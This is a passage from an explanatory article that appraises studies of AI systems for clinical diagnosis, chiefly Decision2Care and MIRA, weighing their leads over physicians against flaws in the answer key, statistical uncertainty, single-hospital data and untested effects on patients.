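The answer key is the diagnosis the hospital recorded for each admission, which is closer to an outcome than to a rating. Its weakness is that it allows only one diagnosis per patient. In one case, a CT scan the day after a patient's gallbladder removal showed bleeding in the abdomen. The system coded the bleeding, and this counted as an error because the recorded diagnosis was the inflammation that had led to the operation.

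Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, measured how often this happens. They asked physicians to review 181 answers from MIRA's successor, an agent that runs on a hospital's own servers, without telling them which diagnosis came from the agent. In 4.4% of cases, the physicians accepted the agent's diagnosis although it disagreed with the record. Errors in the key can also lower the doctors' scores, so they distort the comparison only if they affect one side more. Still, 4.4 points is more than half of the seven-point lead, so the key is good enough to show a large difference between machine and doctors but less reliable for a small one.

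### How large the lead could be

The physicians' 225 correct answers out of 290 have a standard error of √(0.776 × 0.224 / 290), or 2.4 percentage points. The paper's 95% confidence interval for Decision2Care, from 80.2% to 88.7%, implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(2.4² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.3 points

The lead is therefore 7.0 points, with a margin of 1.96 × 3.3, or about 6.4. The true lead could be anywhere from about half a point to 13 points. The two sides' intervals overlap (the physicians' runs from 72.4% to 82.0%), but an overlap like this doesn't mean they tied. The calculation treats the two groups of patients as separate. If many patients were in both, a case-by-case comparison would probably give a narrower range.

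This margin covers chance in which patients were sampled, but not in which doctors took part. Suppose individual doctors' accuracy varies around the average with a standard deviation of six points. That figure is invented, but the two doctors in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment were five to nine points apart. The average of four doctors would then have a further standard error of 6/√4, or three points, and the range for the lead would widen to between two points behind and 16 points ahead. So the machine probably did better than these four doctors, but the evidence that it would beat similar doctors is weak.

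MIRA's lead over the same four specialists is more secure. It was 9.7 points on 311 cases that both worked through, and the same method gives a range of about 4 to 16 points. The range stays above zero even after allowing for differences between doctors.

The paper also reports that Decision2Care predicted death as well as three intensive-care clinicians. In a test on 72 patients, the researchers found no significant difference in how well the system and the clinicians ranked the patients by risk. With so few patients, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. They had deliberately included extra cases that the system got wrong. After they corrected for this, the system's AUROC for death within 30 days was 90% and the clinicians' ranged from 88% to 93%, so it is fair to say that the system did about as well as these three clinicians.

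### Simpler methods and other hospitals

Bao and colleagues did not compare Decision2Care's diagnoses with those of a simple rule. Such a comparison was possible, because the Leeds program for abdominal pain, which had no general ability, did a similar task in 1971. It beat senior doctors by about 12 points, a larger lead than Decision2Care's, but the patients were different, so the two leads don't show which system is better.

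For forecasts of death in intensive care, the paper does compare the system with simpler methods, three standard severity scores that turn a patient's measurements into points. With 12 hours of records against the scores' 24, Decision2Care clearly beat all three for patients with brain injuries or bleeding in the brain, but there was no clear difference for the other six conditions. An earlier forecast of equal accuracy can still be useful, but for those six conditions, a hospital that doesn't need the forecast 12 hours sooner would gain little.

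Every diagnosis in the comparison comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as do the emergency records in the studies of MAI-DxO and of OpenAI's o1 and the cases used for MIRA. Several of the best-known wins on real records share one hospital, with one way of writing notes, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the systems would do elsewhere. The Leeds program did much worse at other hospitals, which is a reason to check.

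Bao and colleagues also tested the forecasts of death at a second hospital, Stanford. The AUROC for death within 30 days was 81% among 555 patients with blood clots in the lung, not significantly different from the result in Boston. A second test, on pneumonia, had only 78 patients and six deaths, too few to show much. The results are encouraging for the forecasts, but the diagnoses remain untested outside Boston.

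### Patients and doctors

Nobody acted on the system's answers, because the patients had left hospital before the study began. The paper comes closest to measuring care when it compares drug orders. Reviewed against guidelines, 88.2% of Decision2Care's decisions were appropriate, compared with 81.4% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. This apparent second win over doctors covers only patients whom the system had diagnosed correctly, so it leaves out the 71 it got wrong and any harm from treating them for the wrong disease.

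A treatment can also follow guidelines and still be wrong for a particular patient. The system chose an operation for all 147 appendicitis patients it diagnosed correctly, while the hospital recorded one for 92.5% of them. The other 11 or so may have had good reasons to avoid surgery, or the hospital may have made mistakes, and we can't tell which from this comparison. As in the Kenyan trial, a better score is not yet evidence that patients end up healthier.

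Whether doctors would use the system is also unknown. Cost and time would not stop them, since a case costs about a quarter of a cent. The system can also report how confident it is and leave uncertain cases to a clinician. It was confident about 269 of the 546 patients and right about 265 of them. But 130 of the 269 had appendicitis, all correctly diagnosed, and doctors who already feel sure of that diagnosis may see little reason to consult the system, much as the Pittsburgh doctors saw little reason to fill in a chest-pain worksheet. A reviewer can trace each decision step by step, which may help to win trust, though MYCIN could also explain its reasoning and no hospital adopted it.

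### The verdicts together

| Check | Verdict on Decision2Care's lead | Finding that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Range of diagnoses | Narrow: seven diseases, mostly abdominal | A similar lead among patients whom nobody selected by diagnosis |
| Inputs | Uneven, probably in the machine's favour | The same lead when physicians also start with the written history |
| Human baseline | Relevant, but only four physicians from an earlier study | More physicians, working on the same cases |
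| Answer key | Good, but too strict for some patients | Physicians finding that the strictness hurts one side more |
| Uncertainty | Between about half a point and 13 points, before allowing for differences between doctors | A case-by-case comparison |
| Simple rule | Missing for diagnosis | A simple program matching or losing to the system on the same records |
| Other hospitals | Untested for diagnosis | Results from a hospital with different staff and notes |
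| Effect on patients | Untested | A randomised trial that follows patients' health |
| Likelihood of use | Unknown, though cheap and fast | A count of how often doctors consult it and change a decision |

A claim about MIRA would rate better on inputs, baseline and uncertainty, because both sides did the same cases under the same conditions and the lead was larger. The range of diagnoses and the hospital would still limit what the result showed.

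Some findings would change one verdict but not another. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to a chatbot before an urgent care appointment. Safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, and patients were highly satisfied. A similar study of Decision2Care would help show whether people would use it, but without a comparison group it would not show whether patients did better.

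If a simple program matched Decision2Care, the hospital could get the same benefit from the simpler tool, though Decision2Care's lead over physicians would be just as large.

### Two headlines

A careless editor might write, "AI diagnoses emergency patients better than doctors, in two seconds." Each part has some basis in the paper, but the "emergency patients" were people admitted with one of seven diseases, and the "doctors" were four physicians in an earlier experiment. The two seconds don't include the blood tests and scans, which the AI doesn't speed up.

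The strongest headline the evidence allows is "AI beats four physicians by about seven points at diagnosing seven common conditions in past records from one US hospital". It still reports a win, and it includes the size and setting of that win, which a vaguer version such as "AI may help doctors diagnose" would omit. If a new study found the same lead at three more hospitals, only "one US hospital" would need to change.

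### Where a sceptic goes wrong

MIRA's win on seven diseases doesn't establish general ability, or skill with chest pain, but the narrow range is no reason to doubt the result for those seven. If its lead of nearly ten points held up in ordinary use, about ten more patients in every hundred with these conditions would get the right diagnosis, which should matter to a hospital that sees them every day. The AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial also did a single task, and it saved radiologists a lot of work.

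AI can also beat clinicians when the diagnosis isn't limited to a short list of diseases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used 539 patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, covering conditions of the brain, lungs, heart, kidneys and other organs. Specialists gave reference diagnoses for 300 of them. All ten LLMs scored higher on average than the diagnoses ward staff had made during ordinary care. More than half of the 300 were cases on which the models and the ward disagreed most, which could have skewed the result, but the findings were much the same in the cases chosen at random. Other LLMs did the scoring, after the researchers had calibrated them against the specialists, so the size of the lead is less certain than its direction.

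On the same 546 admissions, MIRA's successor, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, was right 91.7% of the time, five points more often than Decision2Care. A sceptic who treated seven points as the limit would therefore underestimate current systems.

A different mistake with the chest-pain study would be to judge the best model, which was right only half the time, without checking how doctors did. Wu and colleagues gave the test to four emergency physicians in China. On the 307 usable cases, the physicians averaged 2.7 out of 5 and the best model 3.4. The physicians missed 34% of the most dangerous conditions, compared with 25% for that model. This baseline is weak because the physicians read machine-translated cases and some rushed, so the researchers had to discard answers submitted in under 30 seconds. The comparison can't show that the model is better than emergency physicians, but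 it does show that being right half the time on these cases is not obviously a poor result.
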